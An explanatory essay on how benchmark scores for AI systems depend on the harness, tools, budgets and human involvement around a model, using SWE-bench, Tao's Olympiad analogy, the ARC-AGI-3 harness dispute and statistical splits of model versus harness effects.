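# Comparing AI capability fairly: the model, its tools and the whole system around it

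## What is being tested when an AI system takes a benchmark?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. AI companies, independent testers and academics use benchmarks to compare AI models with each other, with earlier models and with people. The public usually sees the result as a single score next to the model's name. But that score also depends on the software that produces the model's instructions and passes its output to other programs, and on how long the model is allowed to run, how many tries it gets and what counts as a pass. Changing any of these can change the score, sometimes by a lot, even when the model stays the same.

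### One coding task, from prompt to score

SWE-bench Verified is a popular benchmark of 500 programming problems. Each problem consists of a bug report from a real software project and a copy of the project's code, and the task is to change the code to fix the bug. Suppose that in one problem, a calendar program crashes on 29 February.

Before the bug report reaches the model, a program called the harness builds a prompt around it, with instructions for the job, a list of available commands and the format for issuing them. The harness, which many writers call a scaffold, also gives the model tools, manages its memory and contains the rules for when to retry or stop. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product, is a harness. So is mini-SWE-agent, a much simpler program that testers use to run many models through the same procedure.

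The harness sends the prompt to the model, a trained network that turns input text or images into output. The model's weights, which are the numbers that training produced, stay fixed during the test. The harness also sends some settings with the prompt. Temperature controls how much chance affects the choice of each word, and a cap limits the length of the output. Reasoning effort controls how much intermediate text the model produces before it answers or acts. The same model can get quite different scores at low and high effort, so a results table may list it more than once.

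The model outputs only text, so it cannot open a file itself. Its first output might be a request to search the project for the word "February". The harness runs the search, adds the result to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model. This cycle then repeats, perhaps a hundred times. A tool is any program that a model can use in this way, such as a file search, an editor, a calculator or a web browser. If the conversation outgrows the model's limit on input length, the harness may summarise the older part. Harnesses also differ in how they handle a garbled command. One returns an error message and carries on, which delays the system by a few seconds, while another ends the run, so the system fails the whole task.

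The test also depends on the computers it runs on. The edits happen in an execution environment, a sealed-off virtual computer that the testers have to build and keep working. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs many benchmarks itself, OpenAI could run only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems when it tested its models o3 and o4-mini, because of infrastructure problems. The model itself runs on a provider's servers, and if its weights are downloadable, any of several companies may be the provider. Epoch AI put the same questions to the same open models through different providers and got different scores. Some providers returned empty or cut-off answers. One of them, Amazon Bedrock, did not receive the correct reasoning-effort setting from the intermediary service that passed on the requests, so one model performed the same at all three levels of effort, which could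 be mistaken for evidence that thinking longer does not help it.

The run ends when the model outputs a message that the bug is fixed, or when it reaches a limit. The inference budget is how much a system may use on a task during a test, measured in tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), time, attempts or money. Giving a system ten minutes to fix a bug is a different test from giving it ten hours to fix the same bug.

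The checker is a procedure outside the model that tests an answer. Here it is a suite of software tests that runs on the changed code. In other benchmarks it may be a few lines of code that look for the right letter in a multiple-choice answer, or a second language model that grades the answer. The test is easier if the system can consult the checker along the way than if it is checked only at the end, just as an exam is easier for a student who can hand in an answer, hear that it is wrong and try again.

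Pass@1 is the share of tasks a system solves when it gets one attempt at each. Testers often run the whole benchmark several times and average the results, which measures pass@1 more precisely. If they instead allow five attempts at each task and count it as solved when any of the five works, they are measuring pass@5, which is almost always higher.

The people involved are the hardest part of the system to see from outside. They write the prompt, quite possibly after trying several, restart runs that crash, and choose which results to publish. That may be all they do on a coding benchmark, but on an open research problem they may also choose the problem, suggest an approach and read the drafts.

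### Model, system and whole operation

A score can describe the model as tested through a minimal interface, with the same plain prompt for every model, few or no tools, and one attempt. This is about as close as a test comes to measuring the network itself, but even a minimal interface involves choices. GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test with just 198 questions, needs very little setup, yet Epoch AI found that four public programs for running it use different instructions and default temperatures ranging from 0 to 1. When Epoch AI tried different prompts and temperatures on one model, the average scores ranged from 74 to 80 percent, though chance alone could account for that gap on so short a test.

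A score can also describe a system, meaning a model with its harness and tools, which is what a customer uses. Some researchers try to improve the system without changing the model. *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (2025) presents a procedure that checks and refines proofs and works with different models. According to its title, the medal was won with this procedure.

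The score can instead describe the whole operation, which is the system plus everything else that produced the result: parallel runs, outside checkers, hardware, budget and people.

Take an invented headline, "Heron solves 90 percent of coding test", and suppose that these are the facts behind it.

| What ran | Tasks solved, out of 100 |
| --- | --- |
| Heron with a plain prompt and basic tools, one attempt | 62 |
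| Heron inside its maker's coding product, one attempt | 74 |
| Eight runs of that product on each task, a second model picking the best answer, engineers restarting stuck runs | 90 |

The headline score of 90 percent is accurate for the whole operation. Nobody has cheated, and a company willing to pay for eight runs and an engineer may well get the same result. But the score overstates how well the system performs on its own, and a subscriber to the product should expect about 74 percent. It overstates the model's own performance even more.

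It is misleading to compare Heron's 90 with the 70 tasks that a rival model, Kestrel, solved with the plain prompt, because Heron solved only 62 with that prompt. Kestrel's lead with the plain prompt doesn't settle which one to buy, though. Kestrel might gain almost nothing from a better harness, and Heron's product would then still be stronger at 74. Anyone asking which is better first has to specify what they are comparing, such as the models with the same prompt or the finished products.

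Two adjustments will come up often. A cost-adjusted comparison reports each score with its cost, or holds spending equal. If Heron's product costs $2 a task and the eight-run operation costs $20, the operation spent ten times as much per task to solve 16 more tasks, and it is fair to ask what Kestrel could do with $20 a task. A reliability-adjusted comparison accounts for how consistently a system succeeds on repeated attempts at the same task. Heron's product might solve 74 tasks in a typical run but only 55 of them in every one of five runs. The lower figure is more useful to someone who plans to leave the product working unattended.

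### Tao's Olympiad team

The mathematician Terence Tao made this argument with people in place of machines in July 2025, around the time that OpenAI and Google announced gold-medal scores on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, the main world contest for high-school students. He thought that AI capability varies by "several orders of magnitude", depending on the resources and assistance that people give the tool and on how they report the results. People are tempted, he wrote, to treat it instead as "a singular quantity", with a task either within reach of current tools or not.

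Each country sends six students to the Olympiad with a team leader, who is often a professional mathematician. On each of two days, the students have four and a half hours to solve three problems with pen and paper, and they may not communicate with each other or the leader. Tao then imagined seven changes to these rules. Zvi Mowshowitz (2025), in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, reprinted Tao's whole thread. The left column below follows Tao's list, and the right column adds the nearest counterpart to each change in a test of AI.

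| Change to the Olympiad | Counterpart in a test of AI |
| --- | --- |
| Students get several days for each problem, or the leader puts them in a costly machine in which months or years pass during the exam | A larger inference budget; more or faster hardware |
| The leader rewrites the problems in a form that the students find easier | People or software rework the prompt |
| Students may use calculators, algebra software, proof assistants, textbooks and the internet | Tools |
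| All six work on one problem together and share partial progress and dead ends | Parallel runs that exchange results |
| The leader suggests promising approaches and steps in when a student is stuck on a hopeless one | Human steering during the run |
| Each student gives the leader a solution, and the leader submits only the best | Several attempts, then selection |
| No student finds a satisfactory solution, and the leader withdraws the team without anyone noting that it took part | Failures that nobody publishes |

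In every version the students still produce the solutions themselves, just as "the AI wrote the proof" remains true. But Tao argued that a team that might not always reach bronze under the normal rules could reliably reach gold under some of the altered ones.

He gave no unit for his "several orders of magnitude" (each a factor of ten). The Olympiad marks contestants out of 42, and a score on that scale can't sensibly vary by a factor of a thousand, so the phrase is best read loosely as a statement about scores. It makes more sense for inputs, such as the hours or dollars that separate a quick, low-budget single try from a lavish operation.

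Quiet withdrawal differs from the other items in the list because it changes only what the public hears, not the students' work. Tao (2026) returned to this issue in January, writing that people who try an AI tool on an open problem and get nowhere have little incentive to report it, and that such reports spread less when they do appear. He recommended a project that was recording both failures and successes on open problems, including those left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The success rate on the Erdős problems was then about one or two percent. With more than 600 of them open, that still produced an impressive number of solutions, and somebody who heard only about the solutions could easily have guessed a far higher rate. Reporting was still incomplete in August 2026, when Willison (2026), commenting on a set of proofs from OpenAI, observed that there was no news of how many problems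 the company had spent $2,000 on without reaching a solution.

Mowshowitz, who writes a long-running newsletter on AI, called Tao's objections valid but thought they made little difference. He argued that nearly any high-school student given all of these advantages at once, except proof assistants, internet searches and hints that give away the first point, would still almost always score zero. He also saw nothing unfair about parallel runs, since AI can work that way in real use too. He concluded that test conditions matter mainly for ranking models that are fairly close in ability.

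That seems right as an answer to anyone who would use Tao's list to dismiss a gold medal altogether. Extra time alone would not turn an average student into a medallist, so a system that wins gold with extra time has still done something remarkable. But Tao was warning about comparisons between AI models, and between models and human contestants, and to make those one mostly needs to know the conditions. In 2025 outsiders could not check them. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren't Impressed* reported that the Olympiad's president, Gregor Dolinar, said his organisation could not validate the AI companies' methods, including the amount of computing and "whether there was any human involvement". Tao declined to comment on any self-reported competition result unless the company had disclosed its method before the competition.

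A year later, in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, Tao (2026) expressed the same idea by writing the claim that AI can do research mathematics as a template: some AI tools will, at some expense and with some level of human supervision, accomplish some research-level tasks in some fields, with some success rate and at some level of correctness and quality. Two people can disagree over whether AI "can do" research mathematics just because they have filled in each "some" differently. Tao thinks much of the public evidence leaves out several of these details, often including the number of attempts, the amount of human help and the computing power.

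His example of better practice was First Proof, an independent project that tests AI on research problems whose solutions have never appeared online. Its second batch tested four AI systems, built on models that were publicly accessible as of 28 May 2026, on ten problems. Experts refereed the answers, and the computing cost tens to hundreds of dollars per problem. Seven of the ten problems received a passing solution from at least one system. This account gives most of the information needed to interpret the result, but seven is the combined score of four systems, and each system may have solved fewer.

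## Can a model be tested apart from the software around it?

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of computer games that the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit, released in March 2026 to test how well AI models learn something unfamiliar. The foundation wanted to measure the models themselves, so it put very little software between them and the games. In July, OpenAI changed two settings in that software and almost tripled the score of one of its models. An argument followed about what it means to test a model.

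### The games and the score

Each game takes place on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. A player can press a few keys, click on a cell or undo a move. Nothing changes between moves, so reflexes don't matter. There are no instructions, so the player has to discover what the controls do and what counts as winning. Later levels combine the rules of earlier ones. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the technical report on the benchmark, describes 25 public games, 55 "semi-private" games for testing commercial models and 55 fully private ones for a competition. ARC Prize keeps the semi-private games secret, but it has to send them to the AI companies' servers during a test.

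The score measures action efficiency relative to people. For each level that a model completes, ARC Prize divides the number of actions a typical person needed (roughly the median among those who finished the level) by the number the model needed, and squares the result:

level score = (human actions ÷ model actions)², up to a cap of 115 percent

A model that takes 20 actions where a person takes 10 scores 25 percent for the level. With 100 actions, it would score 1 percent. In official runs, ARC Prize stops a model at five times the human number of actions, so a level finished right at that limit scores 4 percent.

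Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth one fifteenth of the score and the last five fifteenths. Suppose a model clears the first level at human pace, the second with twice as many actions as a person and the third with five times as many, and then gets stuck. It earns (1 × 100 + 2 × 25 + 3 × 4) ÷ 15, or about 11 percent, although it completed three of the five levels. The score depends only on actions, so thinking longer before each one doesn't lower it.

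When the benchmark came out, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5 percent.

### Why GPT-5.6 Sol kept relearning the games

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 percent on ARC-AGI-3's semi-private games in July. This puzzled the company, because the same model had solved open problems in mathematics and finished a Pokémon game. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* had examined replays of earlier models' games. OpenAI staff did the same for Sol and blamed the harness, the software around the model. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that on the public games Sol scored 13.3 percent in the official harness and 38.3 percent with two settings from OpenAI's own products switched on. With those settings, it also produced about a sixth as much output. By OpenAI's estimate, the average person in ARC Prize's tests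 would have scored 48 percent.

Both settings concern memory. Before each reply, models like Sol produce reasoning that the user doesn't see. In a hypothetical game, stepping on a striped tile opens a gate. On the first turn, the model receives the grid, reasons that it probably controls the blue square and that the striped tile looks like a switch, and decides to test this by moving left. Its reply contains little more than the name of the key to press. The harness makes the move and deletes the reasoning.

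On the second turn the model receives the first grid, the move and the new grid, with almost nothing about why it moved left. It has to work out again which square it controls and what the tile might do, and it may well reach a different answer. The same thing happens on every later turn. The scoring rule doesn't count this extra thinking, but the score suffers when the model repeats an experiment because it no longer has the conclusion, or abandons a plan halfway because it can't see that there was one.

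The official harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. A grid has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell there was room for only about 42 grids. One level in the public games takes people around 50 moves, and a model that took as many would lose the record of its first moves before it finished. The oldest messages also cover the early levels, where players learn the basic rules they need later.

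OpenAI's version kept the hidden reasoning in the conversation from one move to the next. It also summarized the older conversation instead of cutting it, a method OpenAI calls compaction. With these changes, Sol finished all six levels of one game in which no leading model had got past the first level on the official leaderboard.

Sol could keep notes in the official harness by writing them in its visible replies, which the harness passed on to the next turn. In June, ARC Prize's thread *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) said that GPT and Gemini models, unlike the others, tended to reply with a bare action instead of thinking out loud. ARC Prize therefore rewrote its prompt to tell models explicitly that their text would carry forward, but because of the cost it did not retest the six models it had already tested. Sol was tested after the rewrite and still left itself only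 brief notes. One can say that Sol failed at part of the test, which was to decide what was worth writing down, or equally that OpenAI had trained Sol to keep its plans in a place that the harness emptied after every move.

François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, accepted much of the complaint. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that he ruled out harnesses "custom-made to solve the benchmark" but allowed general settings that any customer can use. He saw "a potential parity issue" in running each company's models with different settings, but thought this acceptable if testers clearly report the settings and cost.

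The Decoder also asked whether ARC Prize had tested OpenAI's models through an older interface that lacked features Anthropic's interface already offered. If so, the official July scores of 7.8 percent for Sol and 30.2 percent for Claude Opus 5 came from unequal conditions, even though ARC Prize produced both. The outlet's headline comparison was also unequal, because it ranked Sol's 38.3 percent on the public games above Opus 5's 30.2 percent on the semi-private games.

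### GPT-6 Astra in both harnesses

In September ARC Prize tested OpenAI's next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, both ways. What it now calls the Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface, and the model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness uses the memory features that the model's maker designed for it, which for Astra meant retained reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores on the semi-private games:

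| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

ARC Prize runs each test once, so the small differences in the right-hand column mean little. In the left-hand column, scores rise sharply with reasoning effort, except that Astra scored twice as high with no effort as with low effort. A plausible explanation is that with hidden reasoning switched off, Astra reasoned in the visible reply, which the harness kept. At low effort, it would have done a little hidden reasoning, which was then lost.

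With the provider's harness, Astra scored 96.7 percent even with no reasoning effort, 34 points above its best score in the standard harness. This also complicates OpenAI's explanation from July. At that setting the model produces no hidden reasoning to preserve, so the rise from 35.2 to 96.7 percent must come mostly from how the harness handled a long conversation.

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, said that the model "saturates" the benchmark with a score of 99.9 percent. Many news reports compared this score with Sol's 7.8 percent. The technology news site TNW did too, as it admits in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. The comparison is misleading because the two runs used different harnesses as well as different models. A similar change of harness had raised Sol's own score on the public games by 25 points, and the comparison credits that kind of gain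 to the Astra model.

Comparing 62.7 percent with 7.8 percent avoids the problem, since both scores come from the standard harness and the semi-private games. The comparison assumes the harness stayed the same between July and September. ARC Prize mentions no revision in its account of the Astra test, and its description matches what OpenAI found in July, that the harness keeps visible notes from move to move but not hidden reasoning. The new prompt dates from 1 June, before both tests.

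It is less clear whether spending limits affected the scores. ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy* caps a run at $10,000, and Astra's best standard run cost about $26,000. If the cap cut some of Sol's games short, its 7.8 percent is a little low. But OpenAI did not have to apply the cap when it tested Sol on the public games in the official harness, and Sol still scored only 13.3 percent, so spending can hardly account for a gap of 55 points.

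TNW's headline therefore errs in the opposite direction, by overstating the harness's effect. If the harness alone had produced 99.9 percent, Sol should have come close to that with its memory restored, but it reached 38.3 percent. Astra played much better than Sol in either harness.

The choice of harness can also change which of the newest models ranks first. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 100 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 97.7 percent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, both from November. It gives one score per model without naming the harness, but these are evidently not standard-harness scores. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026) quotes ARC Prize's figure of 70.3 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra in the standard harness, and his *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (November 2026) gives 79 percent for Claude Fable 5.2. So Anthropic's model leads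 by almost nine points in the standard harness, while OpenAI's leads by about two in the scores listed in *Results*. A two-point gap between single runs near the top of the scale is weak evidence of a real difference. The nine-point gap is more informative, though it also rests on one run per model.

### Harnesses from outside

Other developers have achieved scores with Claude Opus 5 far above its official one. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports an official score of 30.2 percent at high reasoning effort, the only level there was time to test. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* describes a run with an open-source toolkit for building agents and mentions a perfect score for Nvidia's harness, AVO. Banwait's *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) lists a third harness, Prime Agent.

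| Harness around Claude Opus 5 | Games | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ARC Prize's official harness | Semi-private | 30.2% |
| Prime Agent | Public | 95.5% |
| Strands Agents | Public | 99.95% |
| Nvidia's AVO | Public | 100% |

Strands Agents calls its harness minimal, but the harness includes tools for searching files and running programs, and Opus 5 wrote 734 scripts during the 25 games. This differs from a test in which the model chooses each move with only notes to help it, and the two tests also use different games. Outsiders have little choice about which games they use because, as *Schema* (2026) explains, ARC Prize does not release the other two sets for general academic use.

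ARC Prize keeps public-game scores off its official leaderboard because anyone building a harness can study those games first. To demonstrate this, it released a harness that scores 100 percent on all of them by replaying human moves. There is no sign that Strands Agents did anything similar, and it has published its code. But its result can't show how Opus 5 would do in the same harness on games the harness's developers had never seen.

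It isn't clear which set is harder. The technical report calls the public games materially easier, and Sol and Opus 4.8 both scored higher on them, but ARC Prize's current testing policy says they are harder.

Banwait, an independent researcher, tested one system on both the public and the hidden games. His harness, Sarbloh, uses an open model that runs on a single graphics card. It scored 63.5 percent in one pass through the public games and 16.5 percent on the hidden competition games, which had a nine-hour limit. He had started from Prime Agent's harness, which scored between 0 and 0.27 percent on the hidden games with an open model. The scores aren't directly comparable with Opus 5's 95.5 percent, because the games and hardware differ, but a good harness evidently doesn't make a system capable by itself.

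### Does a model have a raw ability?

One could argue from results like these that a score never measures the model alone, because a model can act only through an interface and its score changes when the interface does. It would then make no sense to ask about the model's "raw" ability.

The premise about interfaces is true, and even more so than the dispute suggests. The philosophers Harding and Sharadin point out in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* that the core of a language model is a function that takes a list of tokens and returns a number for each token in the model's vocabulary. Getting even one word out of it requires a program that turns text into tokens and a rule for choosing the next token from the numbers, so the standard harness doesn't isolate the trained network either. The foundation concedes in its technical report that models might even be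 using their own tools behind the company's interface, which it calls a black box. Still, few people conclude that students have no mathematical ability because they need a question paper and a pen, so needing software doesn't by itself show that a model has no capabilities of its own.

The software around a model can greatly change its score on ARC-AGI-3. Astra's two scores at low effort are 80 points apart. Banwait gave Gemini 3.1 Pro the opening level of one public game in different formats. It used 200 to 300 actions and failed when it received the grid as raw numbers, but needed only 12 to 24 with a picture of the same grid. People need about 10. He tried each format once, on one level, so the exact numbers mean little, but the gap is large.

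The interface matters far less on some other tests, such as GPQA-Diamond, where Epoch AI varied the prompt and temperature. In ARC Prize's early experiments with Opus 4.6, a harness from Duke raised the model's score from 0 to 97.1 percent in a variant of one game, but in another game the model scored 0 with and without the harness. The evidence suggests that scores on long tasks often depend heavily on the interface, by an amount that varies with the model and the task.

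With that correction, it follows that a score describes a model under certain conditions, but not that the model has no abilities of its own. Similarly, solubility is a property of salt, even though salt dissolves in water but not in oil, and chemists state its solubility for a particular liquid and temperature.

In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) attribute much more to the harness. They draw on control theory, the study of systems that correct themselves through feedback, such as thermostats, and treat the harness as the controller. In their account, the model receives only what the harness gives it and keeps nothing from one step to the next unless the harness supplies it again. They conclude that adaptation, recovery from errors and coherence over a long task are properties of the harness, not the model.

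Sol's results support what Zhang and colleagues say about memory. But Astra scored 55 points more than Sol on games that consist largely of exploring, making mistakes and recovering, and no one has reported any difference between their harnesses. Astra's results suggest that a better model also responds better to its errors, whereas Zhang and colleagues hold that it only makes fewer of them. ARC Prize found that Astra developed a compact notation for objects, rules and unfinished plans, and so made much better use of the one form of memory that the harness provided.

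### Capability as a disposition

Harding and Sharadin propose that, roughly, a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried". They put "tried" in quotation marks because they don't assume that models are agents. An evaluator has to specify the background conditions, which include prompts, rules for choosing tokens and scaffolding. A capability is then a disposition, like solubility. Sol therefore has no single raw score on the public games. It is disposed to score about 38 percent if it keeps its reasoning and has its history summarised, and about 13 percent if it doesn't, and both scores are facts about the model.

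The hard part is deciding which conditions to allow. If any harness were allowed, every model could beat all 25 public games, because ARC Prize's replay harness already contains the solutions. Chollet's rule, which bans harnesses made for the benchmark and allows general features, is a reasonable attempt to separate conditions that let a model use its own abilities from those that give it the answer. Retained reasoning is easy to allow because it gives the model back its own earlier text, which contains nothing about the game that the model hadn't worked out itself. A harness with hand-written strategies is ruled out. Running code is a general feature, but it is harder to classify because a program that searches for the shortest route does work that the model would otherwise have to do in text.

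Harding and Sharadin regard the boundary between a model and its scaffolding as largely a matter of convention. They suggest counting a feature of the scaffolding as part of the model to the extent that it stays the same in every evaluation. By that standard, retained reasoning was not part of Sol in July, because ARC Prize tested Sol without it and OpenAI tested Sol with it. It would become part of the model if all evaluators always left it on.

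According to the technical report, chain-of-thought, in which a model reasons in steps before answering, began as something researchers wrapped around GPT-3. OpenAI later built the idea into o1, which it sold as a model. ARC Prize expects the best harness ideas to be built into models too. If they are, the standard harness will gradually measure something different, even if nobody edits its code.

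### Common, native or disclosed

ARC Prize gives three reasons for using a common interface. First, if every model gets the same prompt and the same means of taking notes, differences in score must come from whatever lies behind the company's interface. Second, it wants to measure the intelligence of the model, not that of the people who design harnesses. The scores of 97.1 and 0 percent came from its early experiments, in which it hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games and then tried these harnesses on the rest. Third, it believes that a truly general intelligence should manage with a minimal interface, without tools or a briefing, as people did in its tests.

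A common interface is not necessarily neutral. Deleting hidden reasoning does more harm to a model that does most of its thinking there than to one that reasons in its visible output. The human players, by comparison, could remember their thinking from one move to the next. The experiment with hired researchers is evidence against harnesses designed for particular games, but it has little bearing on a memory setting that OpenAI already used in its products.

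*Position* (2025), which argues that AI evaluations need an explicit theory of capability, describes an approach from educational testing. It treats ability as a set of separate skills, each of which a test-taker has or lacks, and records which skills each question requires. In the simplest version, someone with all the required skills answers correctly with probability 1 − *s*, where *s* is the chance of a slip, and anyone else does so with probability *g*, the chance of a lucky guess. In the standard harness, a long game requires a model both to discover rules and to write good notes, so a low score can't show which skill is missing. The provider's harness requires much less note-taking, so a large difference between the two scores, like Sol's, suggests that the model could discover more than it could preserve in its notes.

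OpenAI argues for testing with the settings it uses in training and in its products. Harding and Sharadin would call such a test ecologically valid, meaning it resembles the conditions of real use. For someone who will use Sol in ChatGPT or in Codex, OpenAI's coding product, 38.3 percent is the better guide, because the 13.3 percent score comes from a setup they won't use. A developer whose own software discards the reasoning should expect something closer to the lower figure. The drawback of native settings is that each company designs part of its own test. The tester, ARC Prize, also can't read the reasoning that OpenAI's servers carry forward.

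Zhang and colleagues accept either a common harness or a grid in which testers run several models in several harnesses. They require disclosure in both cases, and consider comparisons between models on long tasks invalid without it. This strict position is hard to dispute on this benchmark, where one model can score 17.5 or 98.0 percent at the same level of effort. With that much variation, a gap of almost any size between two models could come from undisclosed settings.

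Readers also need to be told clearly which harness produced a score. ARC Prize had published its harness code before July, but even OpenAI was puzzled by Sol's score until its staff examined the games. In September ARC Prize promised to report results from both harnesses and label each clearly. Its results page still shows a single column for ARC-AGI-3, with 7.78 percent for GPT-5.6 and 99.95 percent for GPT-6.

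## How much of a score comes from the model?

A model and a harness produce a score together, so nobody can divide it into a share for each. Most harnesses would score zero without a model, and a model needs a harness to open a file. Researchers can, however, divide the variation in scores when many systems take the same benchmark. Some of the differences come from the model, some from the harness, and some appear only in particular combinations of the two.

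How much the model contributes to a score depends on how much work the harness leaves to it. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme case, a benchmark in which systems collect trade records from an unreliable data service. The harness retried failed requests, paged through the results, removed duplicates and submitted the result, so the model did little more than fill in a template. Two leading models each scored 97.5 out of 100, and a script with no model scored 96.8. The researchers then left decisions about these steps to the models and replaced the grading, which had checked the form of a submission but not whether the records were right. After both changes, eight models scored from 0 to 97.4.

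### Adding up abilities

Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, treats AI systems like students taking an exam. He works in educational measurement, where statisticians have long separated the ability of the test-taker from the difficulty of the questions. His version splits the test-taker's ability into parts:

log-odds of success = model ability + harness effect + pair effect − task difficulty

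The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. A 50 percent chance has log-odds of 0, and a 95 percent chance has log-odds of about 2.9. Unlike percentages, log-odds have no upper limit, so a harness can add the same amount to a strong model's log-odds as to a weak model's.

Suppose a harness adds 0.5 to a model's log-odds of success on every task. It raises a 50 percent chance of success to about 62 percent, but a 95 percent chance only to about 97 percent. The gain in a benchmark score therefore depends heavily on the mix of tasks. If the model has a 50 percent chance on every task, the harness lifts its score from 50 to about 62 percent. If the model has a 95 percent chance on half of the tasks and a 5 percent chance on the rest, its score also starts at 50 percent, but the harness lifts it only to about 52 percent.

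The pair effect covers what the other terms leave unexplained. Heron, the invented model from earlier, solved 62 percent of tasks with a plain prompt and 74 percent in its maker's coding product. If all tasks were equally hard, the product would add about 0.56 to Heron's log-odds of solving a task. Kestrel solved 70 percent with the plain prompt, so the same increase should take it to about 80 percent. If Kestrel reached only 72 percent in the same product, the pair effect would account for the shortfall. Without pair effects, switching harnesses could change which of two models scores higher only by chance.

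Bulut uses all the results to estimate how widely models, harnesses and pairs each vary around their averages. He expresses each estimate as a variance, the square of the standard deviation. The model's share is the variance of the models divided by the sum of the three variances.

### Two coding leaderboards

Bulut analysed 166 public runs of SWE-bench Verified and 143 runs of Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks that a system carries out by typing commands into a computer.

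| Runs | Model | Harness | Pair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-bench Verified, all 166 runs | 53% | 38% | 9% |
| SWE-bench Verified, 109 runs that disclose a single model | 68% | 24% | 7% |
| SWE-bench Verified, 35 runs where models and harnesses cross | 81% | 14% | 5% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, all 143 runs | 88% | 8% | 4% |

The estimate in the top row is hard to trust, because 93 of the 111 models appear in only one harness and 39 of the 65 harnesses ran with only one model. If a start-up enters its own model in its own harness, and neither appears anywhere else, the results determine only the sum of their effects. If the system's log-odds are 1 above average, the model might contribute 1 and the harness 0, or the model 0 and the harness 1, or the model 3 and the harness −2. The statistical method still produces a split, but for runs like this the split comes mostly from the method's assumptions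 about how much models and harnesses vary in general.

Bulut therefore removed every run whose model appeared in only one harness or whose harness had only one model, and repeated this until no more runs dropped out. This left 35 runs, covering ten models and ten harnesses. With so little data, his estimates are very uncertain, with intervals of 54 to 93 percent for the model, 2 to 39 percent for the harness and 2 to 14 percent for the pair. The full leaderboard's estimate of 38 percent for the harness is just inside that range.

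Terminal-Bench 2.0 is better evidence, since 29 of its 55 models appear in more than one harness and most runs include five attempts at each task. The intervals here are 82 to 93 percent for the model and 4 to 14 percent for the harness. Bulut also checked whether a model's ability carries over from one harness to another. He estimated abilities without the runs in Terminus 2, the benchmark's reference harness, and found a correlation of 0.95 between these estimates and the same 25 models' results in Terminus 2.

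He also predicted the scores of runs that he had left out of the analysis. When both the model and the harness had appeared in other runs, his predicted Terminal-Bench scores were off by 4.1 points on average. The average of the same model's other runs was off by 4.9 points. Knowing the harness improved the prediction by less than a point, and on SWE-bench Verified it didn't improve it at all.

A harness share of 8 percent is still not negligible. Variances are squares, so comparing them exaggerates the gap between a large effect and a small one. On Terminal-Bench the standard deviation is about 1.55 for models and 0.47 for harnesses, a ratio of about three to one, whereas the ratio of their variance shares is eleven to one. A harness one standard deviation above average has almost exactly the same effect as the one in the worked example, which raised a 50 percent chance of success to 62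 percent. In the crossed part of SWE-bench Verified, the effect would be about 0.92, enough to raise a 50 percent chance to 72 percent.

The shares also depend on which models are on the leaderboard. The SWE-bench runs span three years, and their scores range from 0.4 to 79.2 percent. From the full leaderboard to the crossed part, the harness variance fell from 1.19 to 0.85, while the model variance rose from 1.66 to 5.11. So the harness share fell mostly because the models in the crossed part were more unequal. On Terminal-Bench, the variances are 2.40 for models, 0.22 for harnesses and 0.10 for pairs. If only a few closely matched models had entered, giving a model variance of 0.10, the harness share would be 52 percent instead of 8, even though every harness would help just as much.

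Teams on both leaderboards chose which models and harnesses to combine, so the pairings weren't random. Presumably few teams submitted a harness that had done badly in their own trials, which would make harnesses look more alike than they are. The pair share also includes luck and anything the labels leave out, such as the harness version, as well as compatibility. *Meta-Harness* (2026) reports a failed attempt to reproduce the 81.8 percent that a harness called ForgeCode had achieved with Claude Opus 4.6 on Terminal-Bench 2. The public code wasn't enough to reproduce the score, which suggests that it depended on unpublished parts.

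### Analyses that credit the harness with more

Gundlach, Brown and colleagues (2026) reached the opposite conclusion in *Just a Wrapper?*, published in August. They used the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which reports cost and accuracy for 18 models on benchmarks in coding, web browsing, science and other areas. The benchmark and the logarithm of the price together explained about half of the variation in the log-odds of the scores. Adding the harness as a predictor improved the fit more than adding the model did.

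Gundlach and colleagues control for price, so their shares concern how well systems do for the money, while Bulut's concern how well they do at any cost. Better models often cost more, so price already accounts for some of the difference between models and leaves less for the model's name to explain. A wasteful harness does badly on this measure even if its accuracy is good.

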